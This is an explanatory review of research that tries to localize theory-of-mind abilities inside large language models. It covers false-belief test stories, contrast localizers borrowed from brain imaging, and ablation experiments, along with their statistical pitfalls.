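# Localizing theory of mind inside large language models: methods, results and what they establish

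## Theory of mind, its tests, and the parts of a language model

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and other mental states to oneself and others, and to reason from them. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 paper on chimpanzees, and developmental psychologists took it up in the 1980s to study children. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can now answer many of the questions that psychologists wrote to test for it. Several groups of researchers have therefore begun looking inside the models for the parts that produce these answers, which is called localization. Much of the logic comes from brain imaging, where scientists look for regions that are more active when a person thinks about what someone else thinks.

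Researchers tend to state a localization result in one short sentence, for example that a few dozen components support theory of mind. How much the result establishes depends on which test they used and what they count as a part of the model. The same sentence can also express several different claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

### One story in five versions

The standard test is the false-belief task, in which a character misses a change in the world and the right answer depends on the character's outdated belief. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Ann moves it to a box, and a child has to say where Sally will look. The child knows the marble is in the box, but giving that location is the wrong answer. Children usually start to get this right between the ages of 3 and 5, according to *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory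 of Mind Measures for Young Children* (Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues, 2020).

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) presents matched stories of this kind written for language models, including one about a taco truck.

| Version | What happens | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Alice sees the truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. | Where would Alice go to find it? | Elm Avenue |
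| True belief | Alice watches Bob move the truck from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, then drives away. | Where would Alice go to find it? | Juniper Lane |
| Outdated photograph | A photographer takes a picture of the truck on Elm Avenue. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. | Where does the photograph show it? | Elm Avenue |
| Updated photograph | Bob moves the truck to Juniper Lane. A photographer then takes the picture. | Where does the photograph show it? | Juniper Lane |
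| No belief or photograph | Bob moves the truck from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane. | Where is it? | Juniper Lane |

The two belief stories have the same characters, streets, final truck position and question, but differ in whether Alice saw the truck move. The correct answer also differs, so a part of the model that only held the upcoming answer would respond differently to the two stories as well. Sahin and colleagues address this by swapping the streets in one story. If the truck in the true-belief version starts on Juniper Lane and ends on Elm Avenue, the answer to both stories is Elm Avenue, and the remaining difference is whether Alice's belief is out of date.

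Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) use pairs of stories that differ even less. In one pair, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The two versions are identical except that Noor sees the swap in the true-belief version and does not see it in the false-belief version. The researchers then add a statement, such as that the pitcher contains almond milk, and label whether it is true and whether Noor would believe it. These labels always agree in the true-belief version and always disagree in the false-belief version, so within either version one label determines the other. Separating a signal about Noor's belief from a signal about the milk therefore requires both kinds of story.

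In both the false-belief story and the outdated-photograph story, something represents the truck's old position, the truck then moves, and the right answer is Elm Avenue. The intended difference is that the outdated representation is a character's belief in the first story and a photograph in the second. Deborah Zaitchik devised this false-photograph task for preschoolers in 1990, and later versions use maps or signs instead of a photograph.

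The match is imperfect, though. The belief question asks where Alice would go, which requires a step from belief to action that the photograph question lacks, and only the belief story gives anybody a wish (Alice wants tacos later). Calling the photograph false is also a bit odd, because it correctly shows where the truck was at the time, whereas Alice is wrong about where the truck is now. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) has a closer control story, in which a printed bus schedule stays in circulation after the agency has moved Route 9 an hour later, so the schedule, like Alice, is wrong about the present.

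*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models pass many theory-of-mind tests but fail some slightly altered versions. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence about how the model produced it.

### Beliefs are one category of seven

False belief is a fairly narrow part of theory of mind. Beaudoin and colleagues reviewed 830 studies that included children under six, found 220 different measures, and sorted what they test into seven categories. Their scheme, Abilities in Theory of Mind Space (ATOMS), covers beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge, percepts (what someone can see or hear) and non-literal communication, which includes irony, white lies and social gaffes. A desire item might test whether a child understands that two people can like different snacks. An intention item might have the child finish an action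 that an adult tried and failed to complete.

The categories divide into 39 sub-abilities. The Sally-Ann story tests one of them, recognizing that someone who didn't see an object being moved has a false belief about where it is. Researchers have studied these abilities very unevenly. Belief measures appear in 75.5% of the studies, emotion measures in 23.9% and intention measures in 4.3%. Tests for language models also seem to concentrate on belief. Tsvilodub and colleagues label their test sets by ATOMS category and acknowledge that a large proportion are false-belief tasks.

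If researchers use false-belief stories to locate part of a model, the finding covers beliefs, and perhaps percepts, since what a character believes depends on what she saw. It doesn't establish whether the same part is involved in understanding desires or irony. *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities* (Dowker, Frye and Tsuji, 2023) notes that psychologists still debate whether theory of mind is a single entity. If it is several abilities, there is little reason to expect them all to be in one place.

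### What counts as a part

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at every position, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Van Duijn and colleagues write this as

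$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + F_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $h_{\ell}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $F_{\ell}$ is that layer's computation. The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Since layers add to it and do not overwrite it, information that an early layer contributes can still be there for a much later layer to use. At the last position, the model turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

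Each layer has attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to the current one, and a feed-forward block, which then works on each position separately. In a belief story, a fact such as Alice having driven away comes early in the text and the question comes at the end, so attention heads have to carry information from the first to the second. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the main model that Sahin and colleagues study, has 48 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,920 heads in all.

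A unit is one coordinate of the vector that a layer outputs. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 units per layer. A unit's activation is its value on a particular text, so it changes with the input. Weights are the billions of numbers learned in training. They determine what each layer computes and stay the same for every input.

Researchers look in different parts of a model for where it handles beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues look for a set of units, at most 1% of the total, while Sahin and colleagues look for attention heads. Others search the weights. Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 that disturbing a sparse pattern of weights makes a model worse at theory-of-mind tasks.

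The remaining option is a direction, which is a weighted combination of units, usually of many units. Suppose two units have activations of 4 and −2 in one story where a belief is outdated, and −1 and 3 in another. In two stories where the belief is up to date, their activations are 2 and −2, then −3 and 3. The second unit takes the same values in both kinds of story, and no cut-off on the first unit separates the two kinds. But the sum of the two activations, which is a reading along a direction, is 2 whenever the belief is outdated and 0 whenever it is up to date. Several directions together make a subspace. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses subspaces of eight dimensions.

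*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) details the drawbacks of each choice. Single units are easy to check one by one, but a unit often responds to several unrelated things, and a layer with n units has 2ⁿ possible sets of units. Heads are few enough to test exhaustively, but almost all have more than one role. Directions can fit a concept more cleanly, but there are infinitely many, so researchers need extra training to find the right one, and what they find depends partly on that training.

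Units, heads and directions overlap but don't correspond one to one. A head adds to many units at once, and a direction can involve every unit in a layer. So the counts don't show whether a result about 1% of the units and a result about 22 heads concern the same mechanism.

The measurements also depend on the position in the text where activations are recorded. Tsvilodub and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Sahin and colleagues all record them at the last token of the input. The input is a story with a statement about the belief in Zhu and colleagues' study, and a story with a question in the other two. These recordings capture what the model computed earlier, such as at the sentence where Bob drives off, only if that information has reached the last token.

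### Four operations

Most of the evidence comes from four things that researchers do to these parts:

- A contrast compares activations on two sets of stories, such as belief stories and photograph stories, and picks out the parts that respond more to one set.
- Ablation disables a part, usually by setting its activations to zero, and measures what the model can no longer do.
- Probing trains a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict a property such as Alice's belief from the model's activations.
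- An activation swap, or interchange intervention, replaces an activation in one run with the same activation from a run on a different text, to see whether the answer changes as a hypothesis predicts.

Steele and colleagues give about the simplest example of a swap. A model reads that Anna believes the cup is blue and, when asked what Anna thinks, answers "blue". The researchers then copy in one small part of the internal state from a run in which the color was red, changing nothing else, and the model answers "red".

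Contrasts and probes only record what the model does anyway. Ablations and swaps interfere with it, which is why they can bear on causes.

### Six claims about one head

Suppose a study concludes that theory of mind is located in a particular attention head, H. That conclusion could mean any of the findings below. Both the head and the findings are hypothetical.

- Selective response: H is more active when Alice's belief is out of date than when a photograph is.
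- Belief information: a linear probe on H predicts correctly, nine times out of ten, which street Alice has in mind.
- Need: with H set to zero, the model gets false-belief questions right no more often than a coin toss would.
- Predicted change: copying H's activation from the story where Alice watches the move into the story where she misses it turns the answer from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane.
- Specificity: with H set to zero, the model still answers photograph questions and does arithmetic as well as before.
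- Generality: H has the same effects in stories about birthday presents and library books, and a second model has a head that works like it.

A head can satisfy most of these without satisfying the others. H might be highly active in every story about Alice, regardless of what she saw. It would then respond selectively but carry no information about what she believes. Or a probe might recover her belief from H even though H is, on average, just as active for photographs.

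An attention head may also contain information that the model doesn't use. Van Duijn and colleagues use the term "causal gap in probing" for this problem, in which a layer can encode a concept that plays no role in the model's answer. They distinguish evidence about what activations encode from evidence about what the model uses. For theory of mind, they rate both kinds of evidence as sparse and the behavioral evidence as extensive.

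It is hard to establish whether the model needs H. If accuracy holds up after researchers disable H, other heads may have taken over its function, an effect for which Mueller and colleagues cite several studies. If accuracy collapses, H may only have passed along the street names, which any question about the story requires. Even a head that the model needs is rarely enough on its own. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) traces skills such as mathematical reasoning and code generation to small sets of attention heads, but finds that further critical processing happens elsewhere in the network.

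Predicting a specific change of answer is a stricter test than predicting a drop in accuracy, since almost any damage can lower accuracy but far fewer interventions will produce "Juniper Lane" in particular. H could still pass this test just by carrying the words of the answer. Exchanging the streets between two stories helps check for this. In the first story, Alice watches the truck go from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. In the second, she misses its move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane. The right answer is Elm Avenue both times. Copying H's activation from the first story into the second therefore changes nothing if H carries the answer, but should shift the second story's answer to Juniper Lane if H carries only the information that Alice is up to date.

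Showing that part of a model is specific to theory of mind means showing that it serves no other ability, and a study can check this only for the abilities it tests. Tsvilodub and colleagues treat specificity as a separate prediction. They expect that disabling the units they select should lower scores on theory-of-mind tests but not on general language tests. They also test whether models can keep track of objects, which is much closer than grammar to what a false-belief question requires. If the selected units do more than support reasoning about minds, disabling them would probably affect object tracking first.

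When testing whether a finding about attention heads generalizes, it is not obvious what counts as the same head in another model. Gemma-2-27B has 46 layers of 32 heads, and Qwen2.5-14B is laid out differently, so a layer and head number does not identify the same head in both. Sahin and colleagues analyze both models. They compare how deep the relevant heads lie and how much they overlap between tasks, but do not try to match individual heads. Their stories involve only first-order beliefs, and they state that the results do not address intentions, desires or beliefs about beliefs.

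## How a localizer selects units, in brains and in models

A localizer compares responses to two sets of stimuli, and researchers use it to choose which parts of a brain or a model to study further. Localizers for language models follow the same logic as those for brain imaging and sometimes use the same stories. They also share the method's main weakness, because the comparison picks up anything that differs between the two sets, and theory of mind is never the only difference.

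### Brain regions that respond to beliefs

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby neurons. It gives one reading per voxel, a small block of tissue. Around 2000, labs in several countries began scanning people during theory-of-mind tasks. Saxe (2024) recounts that they used different tasks, stimuli and scanners but found basically the same group of regions, including the left and right temporo-parietal junction (TPJ), an area behind and slightly above each ear.

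It was less clear what the TPJ contributes. Early studies found it active whether a character acted on a false belief or a true one, and some researchers concluded that it plays no special role in theory of mind. Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, objected that readers of a true-belief story also think about what the character believes. As a control that didn't involve minds, they used short stories about hidden physical processes, such as melting or rusting. Twenty-five adults read these and short stories about false beliefs. In 22 of the 25 adults, voxels near the TPJ responded more to the belief stories.

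But the belief stories, unlike the melting stories, also involved people and an outdated representation. A second experiment therefore included false-photograph stories and descriptions of people's clothes and hair. The TPJ responded more to beliefs than to photographs, and more to stories about mental states than to physical descriptions of people, which had no more effect than descriptions of objects. Seven people took part in both experiments, so Saxe and Kanwisher could use the first to choose voxels and the second to measure their response. In those voxels the signal rose 1.6% above its resting level for false beliefs and 0.7% for false photographs. The separate data matter because voxels chosen for showing a difference will show it again in the same data, even if the difference is noise.

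Dodell-Feder, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2011), in *fMRI item analysis in a theory of mind task*, provided the version of the localizer that researchers later gave to language models. It has ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories. So few stories are enough in people because the brain response is strong. Dufour, Redcay and colleagues (2013), in *Similar brain activation during false belief tasks in a large sample*, call the response highly reliable across individuals and paradigms. They found it similar in adults with and without autism, which many psychologists associate with difficulty in theory of mind, so the size of the response is probably a poor measure of skill.

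Researchers usually run the localizer separately in each person, because brains differ in shape and the responsive patch sits in a slightly different place in each. If researchers align many brains and average them, a voxel at a given coordinate may belong to the patch in one person and to a neighboring region in the next. *Functional Neuroimaging of Theory of Mind* (Koster-Hale and Saxe, 2013) shows the average map of 63 people beside the maps of three individuals for the same contrast. Once researchers have found the regions, they can ask new questions about them. *It's the thought that counts* (Saxe and Powell, 2006) located theory-of-mind regions with belief and photograph stories, then measured their responses to other stories about a character's bodily sensations or thoughts.

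### Objections to the brain-imaging method

In 2006 the journal *NeuroImage* published an exchange about whether localizers are good practice. Karl Friston and colleagues argued that a separate localizer wastes scanning time, since a well-designed experiment can find a region and test it at the same time. They also objected that averaging over a region hides differences between its voxels, and that a region may behave differently in the localizer than in the main task. Rebecca Saxe, Matthew Brett and Nancy Kanwisher replied that localizers let researchers compare the same functional region across people and studies, and require far fewer statistical tests because researchers test one region instead of every voxel in the brain. *Why and how to study Theory of Mind with fMRI* (Saxe, 2006) presents functionally defined regions as an answer to one of the field's main challenges.

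Friston's point about context applies at least as much to language models. A unit that responds differently to belief stories and photograph stories in one prompt format may not do so in another.

Another objection is that the right TPJ could look selective for beliefs because the control stories suppress its activity. People in Saxe and Kanwisher's study took longer over photograph questions than belief questions (2.8 seconds against 2.6), which suggests that greater difficulty doesn't explain the TPJ's stronger response to beliefs. Alicia Callejas, Gordon Shulman and Maurizio Corbetta raised the suppression objection in 2011, after they also found that photograph stories were harder. Those stories seemed to put more load on working memory, and activity in the right TPJ falls as that load rises.

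Saxe and Kanwisher's other comparisons are fairly good evidence against this objection. Reading times for the belief and melting stories were almost identical, at 6.4 and 6.5 seconds, but the TPJ still responded more to the belief stories. It also responded weakly to descriptions of people's clothes, which place little demand on memory. Reading time is a crude measure of memory load, though, and the photograph contrast on its own is still open to the objection.

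Mitchell argues in *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind* that the right TPJ also responds when people redirect their attention in tasks that don't involve beliefs. Defenders of selectivity answer that the two responses come from neighboring regions, with peaks about 6 to 10 millimeters apart. That distance is the thickness of one or two slices in Saxe and Kanwisher's scans, which used 5-millimeter slices. The choice of control condition also matters, because the left TPJ also responds to stories about misleading signs, whereas the right TPJ responds more specifically to mental states.

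Saxe (2018), in *Theory of mind neural basis*, considers it a critical question whether these regions form a system specifically for thinking about minds. She also cites studies of brain damage and magnetic stimulation that point to the same regions. Like ablation, these studies provide evidence about causes.

### From voxels to units

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, carried the method over to language models. They were mainly after units that respond to language, which they found by comparing 240 sentences with 240 strings of non-words. They then used Dodell-Feder and colleagues' twenty stories to look for theory-of-mind units in ten models. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, apply the same procedure to more and larger models and spell out the steps:

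1. Put each story into a prompt with a question and its answer options.
2. Run the model on each prompt separately and record the vector that every layer outputs at every token.
3. Average each unit's activation over the tokens, which leaves one number per unit per story.
4. For each unit, compare the ten belief numbers with the ten photograph numbers using Welch's t.
5. Rank all the units by t and keep the top 1%.

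Welch's t for a single unit is

$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_B - \bar{a}_P}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_B^2}{n_B} + \dfrac{s_P^2}{n_P}}}$$

where $\bar{a}_B$ and $\bar{a}_P$ are the unit's average activations on the belief and photograph stories, $s_B^2$ and $s_P^2$ are the variances across stories, and $n_B$ and $n_P$ are the numbers of stories. Unlike the ordinary t-test, it doesn't assume that the two variances are equal.

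Suppose a unit's activation averages 0.8 on belief stories and 0.5 on photograph stories, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both sets. With ten stories in each set, t is 0.3 divided by 0.134, or about 2.2. Another unit averages 5 and 2, a gap ten times as large, but its standard deviation is 6, so its t is about 1.1 and it ranks lower. The ranking depends on how consistent the difference is, and not on how much later layers depend on the unit. A unit whose activation barely changes and affects nothing can therefore rank first.

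An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers of 4,096 units, or 131,072 in all, and the procedure keeps the top 1%, about 1,310. If the two sets of stories made no difference to any unit and the test were well calibrated, about 5% of the units, or 6,550, would still pass the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by chance, five times as many as the procedure keeps. The top 1% would start at a t of about 2.55, and every unit in it would have a p-value below 0.02.

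A top 1% of units therefore always exists, whether or not the model has a theory-of-mind network. To test whether it has one, researchers have to measure the selected units' responses to new stories or disable the units.

Many units probably respond differently to belief stories and photograph stories for reasons that have little to do with beliefs. Belief stories are full of people who leave rooms and look for things, while photograph stories are full of maps, signs and cameras. A stricter significance test protects against chance differences, but not against differences caused by the stories' other content.

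### Choices that change the selection

Researchers have to decide which tokens' activations to use. AlKhamissi and colleagues use the last token when they look for language units but average over all tokens when they look for theory-of-mind units. Tsvilodub and colleagues always use the last token, and they end their prompt partway through the answer, just before the model has to output either, say, "bowl" or "drawer".

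Averaging a unit's activation over every token of the story favors units that respond to what the text is about. A brief computation barely changes the average. If a unit's activation jumps by 5 at one token of a 100-token prompt, its average rises by 0.05. The last token is a better place to detect the result of the model's reasoning, but units that only represent the upcoming answer are also active there.

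Averaging also makes the length of the stories matter. A model processes tokens from left to right, so its activations on the shared instructions at the start are the same for every story. A unit with an activation of 10 on 40 tokens of instructions and 0 everywhere else would average 4 in a 100-token prompt and 3.3 in a 120-token prompt. If the photograph stories were consistently longer, this unit would get a high t without responding to the stories. AlKhamissi and colleagues matched the lengths of their sentences and non-word strings, but the twenty theory-of-mind stories are ordinary prose.

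Localizers also differ in whether they take the sign of t into account. AlKhamissi and colleagues and Jamaa and colleagues keep the units with the highest positive t, as in brain imaging, where a higher signal means more activity. But a unit's value in a language model can be negative, and later layers can use a low value as easily as a high one. A unit that goes from −5 on photograph stories to −1 on belief stories counts as more active, although its value has moved closer to zero. Tsvilodub and colleagues rank by absolute t instead, so they also select units whose values are consistently lower on belief stories.

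The sign of t also affects the control group. Jamaa and colleagues use the units with the lowest t as controls and describe them as the least involved in the task. In a signed ranking, however, the lowest values are the most negative, so these units are the ones that most consistently respond more strongly to the photograph stories. They distinguish the two sets of stories about as well as the selected units do. Tsvilodub and colleagues take their control units from those with a t close to zero, which fits the description "least involved" better.

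When stories come in matched pairs, a paired test can compare each story with its partner. Suppose a unit's activations are 5, 1 and 9 on three target stories, and 4, 0.2 and 7.9 on their partners. The target is higher by about 1 in every pair. Welch's t is only 0.3 because the activations vary widely from story to story. The paired t is 11 because it uses only the differences within pairs, which are consistent. A paired test can therefore detect small effects that variation between stories would otherwise hide, although this only helps if the partners differ from the targets in the property being studied.

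The number of stories matters most when researchers want a significance threshold and not just a ranking. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one for multiple tests, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For 131,072 units and ten stories per set, a unit would need a t of nearly 8, which requires its two averages to be about 3.5 standard deviations apart. Few units are likely to show a gap that large, so real differences are hard to confirm with so few stories. With 100 stories per set, the required t falls to a little over 5, and a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation is enough. Even modest differences are then significant, so the fixed percentage mostly determines which units are selected.

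AlKhamissi and colleagues select the top 1% of units regardless of p-value. Tsvilodub and colleagues select only units that are significant after correction, up to 1% of the total. In their strictest version, often fewer than 1% of a model's units qualify, so the selected set is smaller, as it should be when there is less to find.

### Four new sets of stories

The twenty original stories have been on a public website for years, so models may have been trained on them. Jamaa and colleagues also consider the stories too narrow. They suggest adding a second contrast, from a study with 48 stories about people in physical or emotional pain and 48 versions without the pain. They would then keep only the units that both contrasts select.

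Tsvilodub and colleagues instead had GPT-5 write 100 new stories for each of 14 conditions, which they grouped into four suites. They gave it five example stories at a time from earlier brain-imaging studies.

| Suite | Target stories | Control stories | Paired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentBeliefs | False beliefs; desires | Outdated photographs or signs; descriptions of people; descriptions of things; hidden physical causes | No |
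| CommunicativeIntent | Deceptive remarks; ironic remarks | Literal remarks; irrelevant remarks | No |
| GameBeliefs | Why a player in a money game made a choice | How much money the player ends up with | Yes |
| MoralIntent | Someone knowingly does harm to another person | Someone accidentally harms themselves | Yes |

GameBeliefs has the tightest control because the target and control questions in each pair follow the same story. In one pair, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes her offer to 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. The target question is what Ben believes about the offer, and the control question is how much money he ends up with. The wording of the story can't explain a difference in activation, but the questions still differ in their wording and in the kind of answer they require, a motive or a number.

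Every item in CommunicativeIntent asks whether a remark was literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless. The right answer is always "deceitful" or "ironic" for a target story and "literal" or "meaningless" for a control story. If the model answers correctly, a unit that only prepares the next word will therefore separate targets from controls almost perfectly, even if it doesn't represent anyone's intentions. This may be why the units selected by CommunicativeIntent are concentrated in the last layers, closest to the output. LatentBeliefs selects units in the middle and late layers. Tsvilodub and colleagues find broadly similar patterns in models of different sizes.

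In AlKhamissi and colleagues' study, the theory-of-mind units were more scattered across the layers than the language units. They suspect this is because they had only ten stories of each kind. Their result is hard to compare with the LatentBeliefs result anyway, because one comes from averages over tokens and the other from the last token.

Tsvilodub and colleagues checked the new stories by using a separate language model to turn them and the originals into vectors, then comparing the two groups. The groups overlapped well in most conditions. They differed for the descriptions of people, because the originals covered only physical appearance and GPT-5 had added things such as habits. The photograph stories also differed slightly. Nobody has yet scanned people's brains as they read the new stories, so it is an assumption that these would activate the same regions as the originals.

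A hundred stories that one model wrote from a few examples may also be more alike than a hundred stories by different people. That would make the variances in Welch's formula too small and the t-values too large.

### Averaging the controls or beating each one

LatentBeliefs has two kinds of target and four kinds of control. The simple way to combine them is to pool the targets, pool the controls, and compute a single t between the two groups. But a unit that responds to any mention of a person could then get a high t, because people appear in all the target stories and are absent from many of the controls.

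The stricter method computes a separate t for every combination of a target and a control, eight in this case, and scores each unit by its lowest t, called the minimum statistic. A unit that responds to people would have a high t against stories about penguins and bus schedules but a t near zero against descriptions of people in raincoats, so its score would be near zero. The idea is sound because a unit for theory of mind should respond more to beliefs than to every control, not just their average.

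However, the method as Tsvilodub and colleagues define it has a flaw. It is designed to reward consistency, but it can rank a less consistent unit above a more consistent one, because they take each unit's lowest signed t and then rank units by its absolute value. Suppose one unit has a t of 6 in all eight comparisons, and another has 6 in seven of them and −7 in the eighth. The first scores 6 and the second scores −7, so the second ranks higher. It is unknown whether many units are like the second one.

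The proportion of units that both methods select is 0.50 for LatentBeliefs and 0.66 for CommunicativeIntent. So even with the same model, stories and token position, changing how the controls are combined replaces a good part of the supposed network.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested whether the activity of the selected units still differed between targets and controls in stories that had not been used to select them. They split the stories into ten parts, selected units with nine, and tested those units on the tenth. They repeated this until each part had served as the test.

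| Selection | Test parts with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| GameBeliefs, MoralIntent, all four suites pooled | At least 9 of 10 |
| LatentBeliefs and CommunicativeIntent, simple method | At least 8 of 10 |
| Minimum-statistic method | 5 to 7 of 10 |

Chance would give a significant result in about one part in twenty, so every version does much better than chance. The minimum statistic probably does worse partly because it depends on only one of several comparisons, and the lowest of eight estimates is noisier than one estimate from all the data. Tsvilodub and colleagues left out the version that combines LatentBeliefs and CommunicativeIntent because of a coding error.

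High reliability here means that the selected units, as a group, respond differently to belief and control stories in a new set from the same source. If GPT-5 habitually used some phrase in the belief stories, that phrase would also appear in the test stories, and units that respond to it would pass. The test also does not show that the same units would be selected each time, since a group can show a reliable difference even if its members change.

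### What brains have and models lack

In a brain, the location of a response is evidence that the response isn't noise. Saxe and Kanwisher looked for connected groups of voxels and found them near the same landmark in 22 of 25 people, which random noise would rarely produce. Brain researchers sometimes keep a fixed percentage of voxels, much as AlKhamissi and colleagues keep a fixed percentage of units, but the brain researchers choose from a small area that earlier studies have linked to the ability.

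Units in a transformer have no such neighborhoods. Unit 17 is next to unit 18 only in the numbering. Renumbering the units throughout the model and moving the weights to match would not change the outputs, so a cluster of selected units within a layer would mean nothing.

The 1,310 selected units are far from independent findings, because units are closely related to their counterparts in other layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a difference that arises early in unit 17 can persist through many layers and be counted at each of them. In the extreme case, 41 coordinates that differ at all 32 layers would fill the entire top 1%.

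Measurement noise makes a voxel's reading vary slightly each time a person reads the same story, but a unit gives the same value every time a model reads it, apart from tiny rounding differences. All the variance in a model's t-test therefore comes from differences between stories. The choice of stories matters even more than in brain imaging, because stories are the only thing the test can generalize over.

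AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, tried to give a model the spatial layout that ordinary transformers lack. Their model, Topo-Omni, appeared in June 2026. They started from a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, which handles text, images and sound, and assigned every unit a fixed position on a two-dimensional sheet. They then trained it further on about 4,400 videos with an extra penalty:

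$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spatial}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{corr}(r_{ij}, d_{ij})\right)$$

Here $r_{ij}$ measures how similarly units i and j respond to the videos, and $d_{ij}$ measures how close together they are on the sheet. The penalty is small when neighboring units respond similarly. A second part of the training kept the model's answers close to the original model's.

The training worked best for vision and sound, where units with similar preferences formed large patches. An otherwise identical model without the penalty had selective units of similar number and strength, but they were scattered. So the penalty mainly rearranged selective units rather than creating them. Clustering increased much less for language, arithmetic and theory of mind. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to testing with text stimuli after spatial training on videos.

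The contrast between false beliefs and false photographs was also the weakest of the three they tested for higher abilities. They report strength as d′, the gap between two average responses in units of their spread, and it was 1.39 for language, 0.54 for arithmetic and 0.15 for theory of mind. If the responses follow bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 1.39 means that a randomly chosen sentence gets a stronger response than a randomly chosen string of non-words about 84% of the time. A d′ of 0.15 means that a belief story gets a stronger response than a photograph story about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

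The theory-of-mind result is nevertheless highly significant in their main test, with a t of 25.4. The sample in that test is the 598 selected units, so the result shows that a small preference is consistent across units, not that any unit has a large one. When they tested units one by one with a corrected threshold of 0.001, no theory-of-mind units passed, and they had to relax the threshold to 0.05 to have any to map.

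## What happens when the selected units are disabled

A localizer always selects some units, so researchers have to test whether the model needs them. Three studies selected units using theory-of-mind stories, set their activations to zero and measured the change in the model's scores. Each also disabled an equal number of other units as a control, because losing 1% of its units can lower a model's scores whatever those units do. One study found an effect beyond that of these controls in four of ten models, and another found none. The third and largest study found a small average effect that depends heavily on one of its eight localizers.

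### A clear result for language, a mixed one for beliefs

AlKhamissi and colleagues began with "language units", which respond more to sentences than to strings of non-words. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". It writes "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" when the top 1% of its language units are disabled, but still writes the normal ending when a random 1% are disabled. Ten models averaged 73% on three sets of language tests. Their average fell to 45% without the language units and to 71% without random units, and disabling the language units lowered scores more in every model.

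The researchers then disabled theory-of-mind units in ten instruction-tuned models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. They tested the models on ToMi, a set of short computer-generated stories in which an object moves while a character is present or absent. ToMi has 231 false-belief questions and 389 true-belief questions, each with two possible answers. The researchers counted the answer to which the model assigned the higher probability. As a control, they disabled random units three times per model and averaged the scores.

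The published version reports an effect in four models and no significant effect in six. These are the false-belief scores, as percentages:

| Model | Intact | Without selected units | Without random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0 | 64.5 | 76.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 63.6 | 49.4 | 59.9 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 78.8 | 62.8 | 72.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.2 | 64.1 | 69.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.8 | 20.8 | 32.5 |
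| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0 | 9.5 | 16.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 50.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 50.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.8 | 93.5 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.8 | 77.1 | 46.9 |

The models in the top four rows are probably the four with an effect. They lose 14 to 16 points when the selected units are disabled and 4 to 10 points when random ones are. Phi-3.5-mini shows why the control matters. It loses 33 points when the selected units are disabled, more than any other model, but it loses exactly as many when random units are disabled.

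False-belief scores can also mislead on their own. A model that always named the object's latest location would get every false-belief question wrong and every true-belief question right. Llama-3.2-3B comes close to this, with 10% on false beliefs and 93% on true ones. Averaging the two scores corrects for this bias, so a model that doesn't track beliefs would score about 50%. Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Falcon-7B all average between 48% and 52% before any units are disabled. These three models have almost no theory-of-mind ability for disabling units to remove, so their results are not really evidence against theory-of-mind units.

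However, the same averaging weakens the positive results. The top four models lose 6 to 10 points on the averaged score when the selected units are disabled, and 4 to 7 points when random units are disabled instead. In Llama-2-13B, disabling random units lowers the score slightly more than disabling the selected ones.

AlKhamissi and colleagues single out Mistral-7B as an example, but the evidence from it depends on how many units they disable. Disabling the selected 1% of units lowers its accuracy by 5.5 points more than disabling a random 1%, a difference that could be chance with 231 questions. At 2%, the gap grows to 26 points, which is hard to attribute to chance. But when 2% of units are disabled in Qwen2.5-7B, the model does better without the selected units (90% correct) than without random ones (60%).

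They report a p-value below 5⁻⁵, or about 0.0003, for the four models with an effect. They probably grouped these four because each showed the effect, and if so, the p-value overstates the evidence.

AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that theory-of-mind units may be sparser than language units or harder to identify. They also note that they used only one theory-of-mind test and studied no large models.

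Even the language result shows only that the units are necessary for language, not that they are specific to it. Without them, a model can't understand its input, so it fails every task given in words. In people, by contrast, damage to the brain's language areas can leave theory of mind largely intact.

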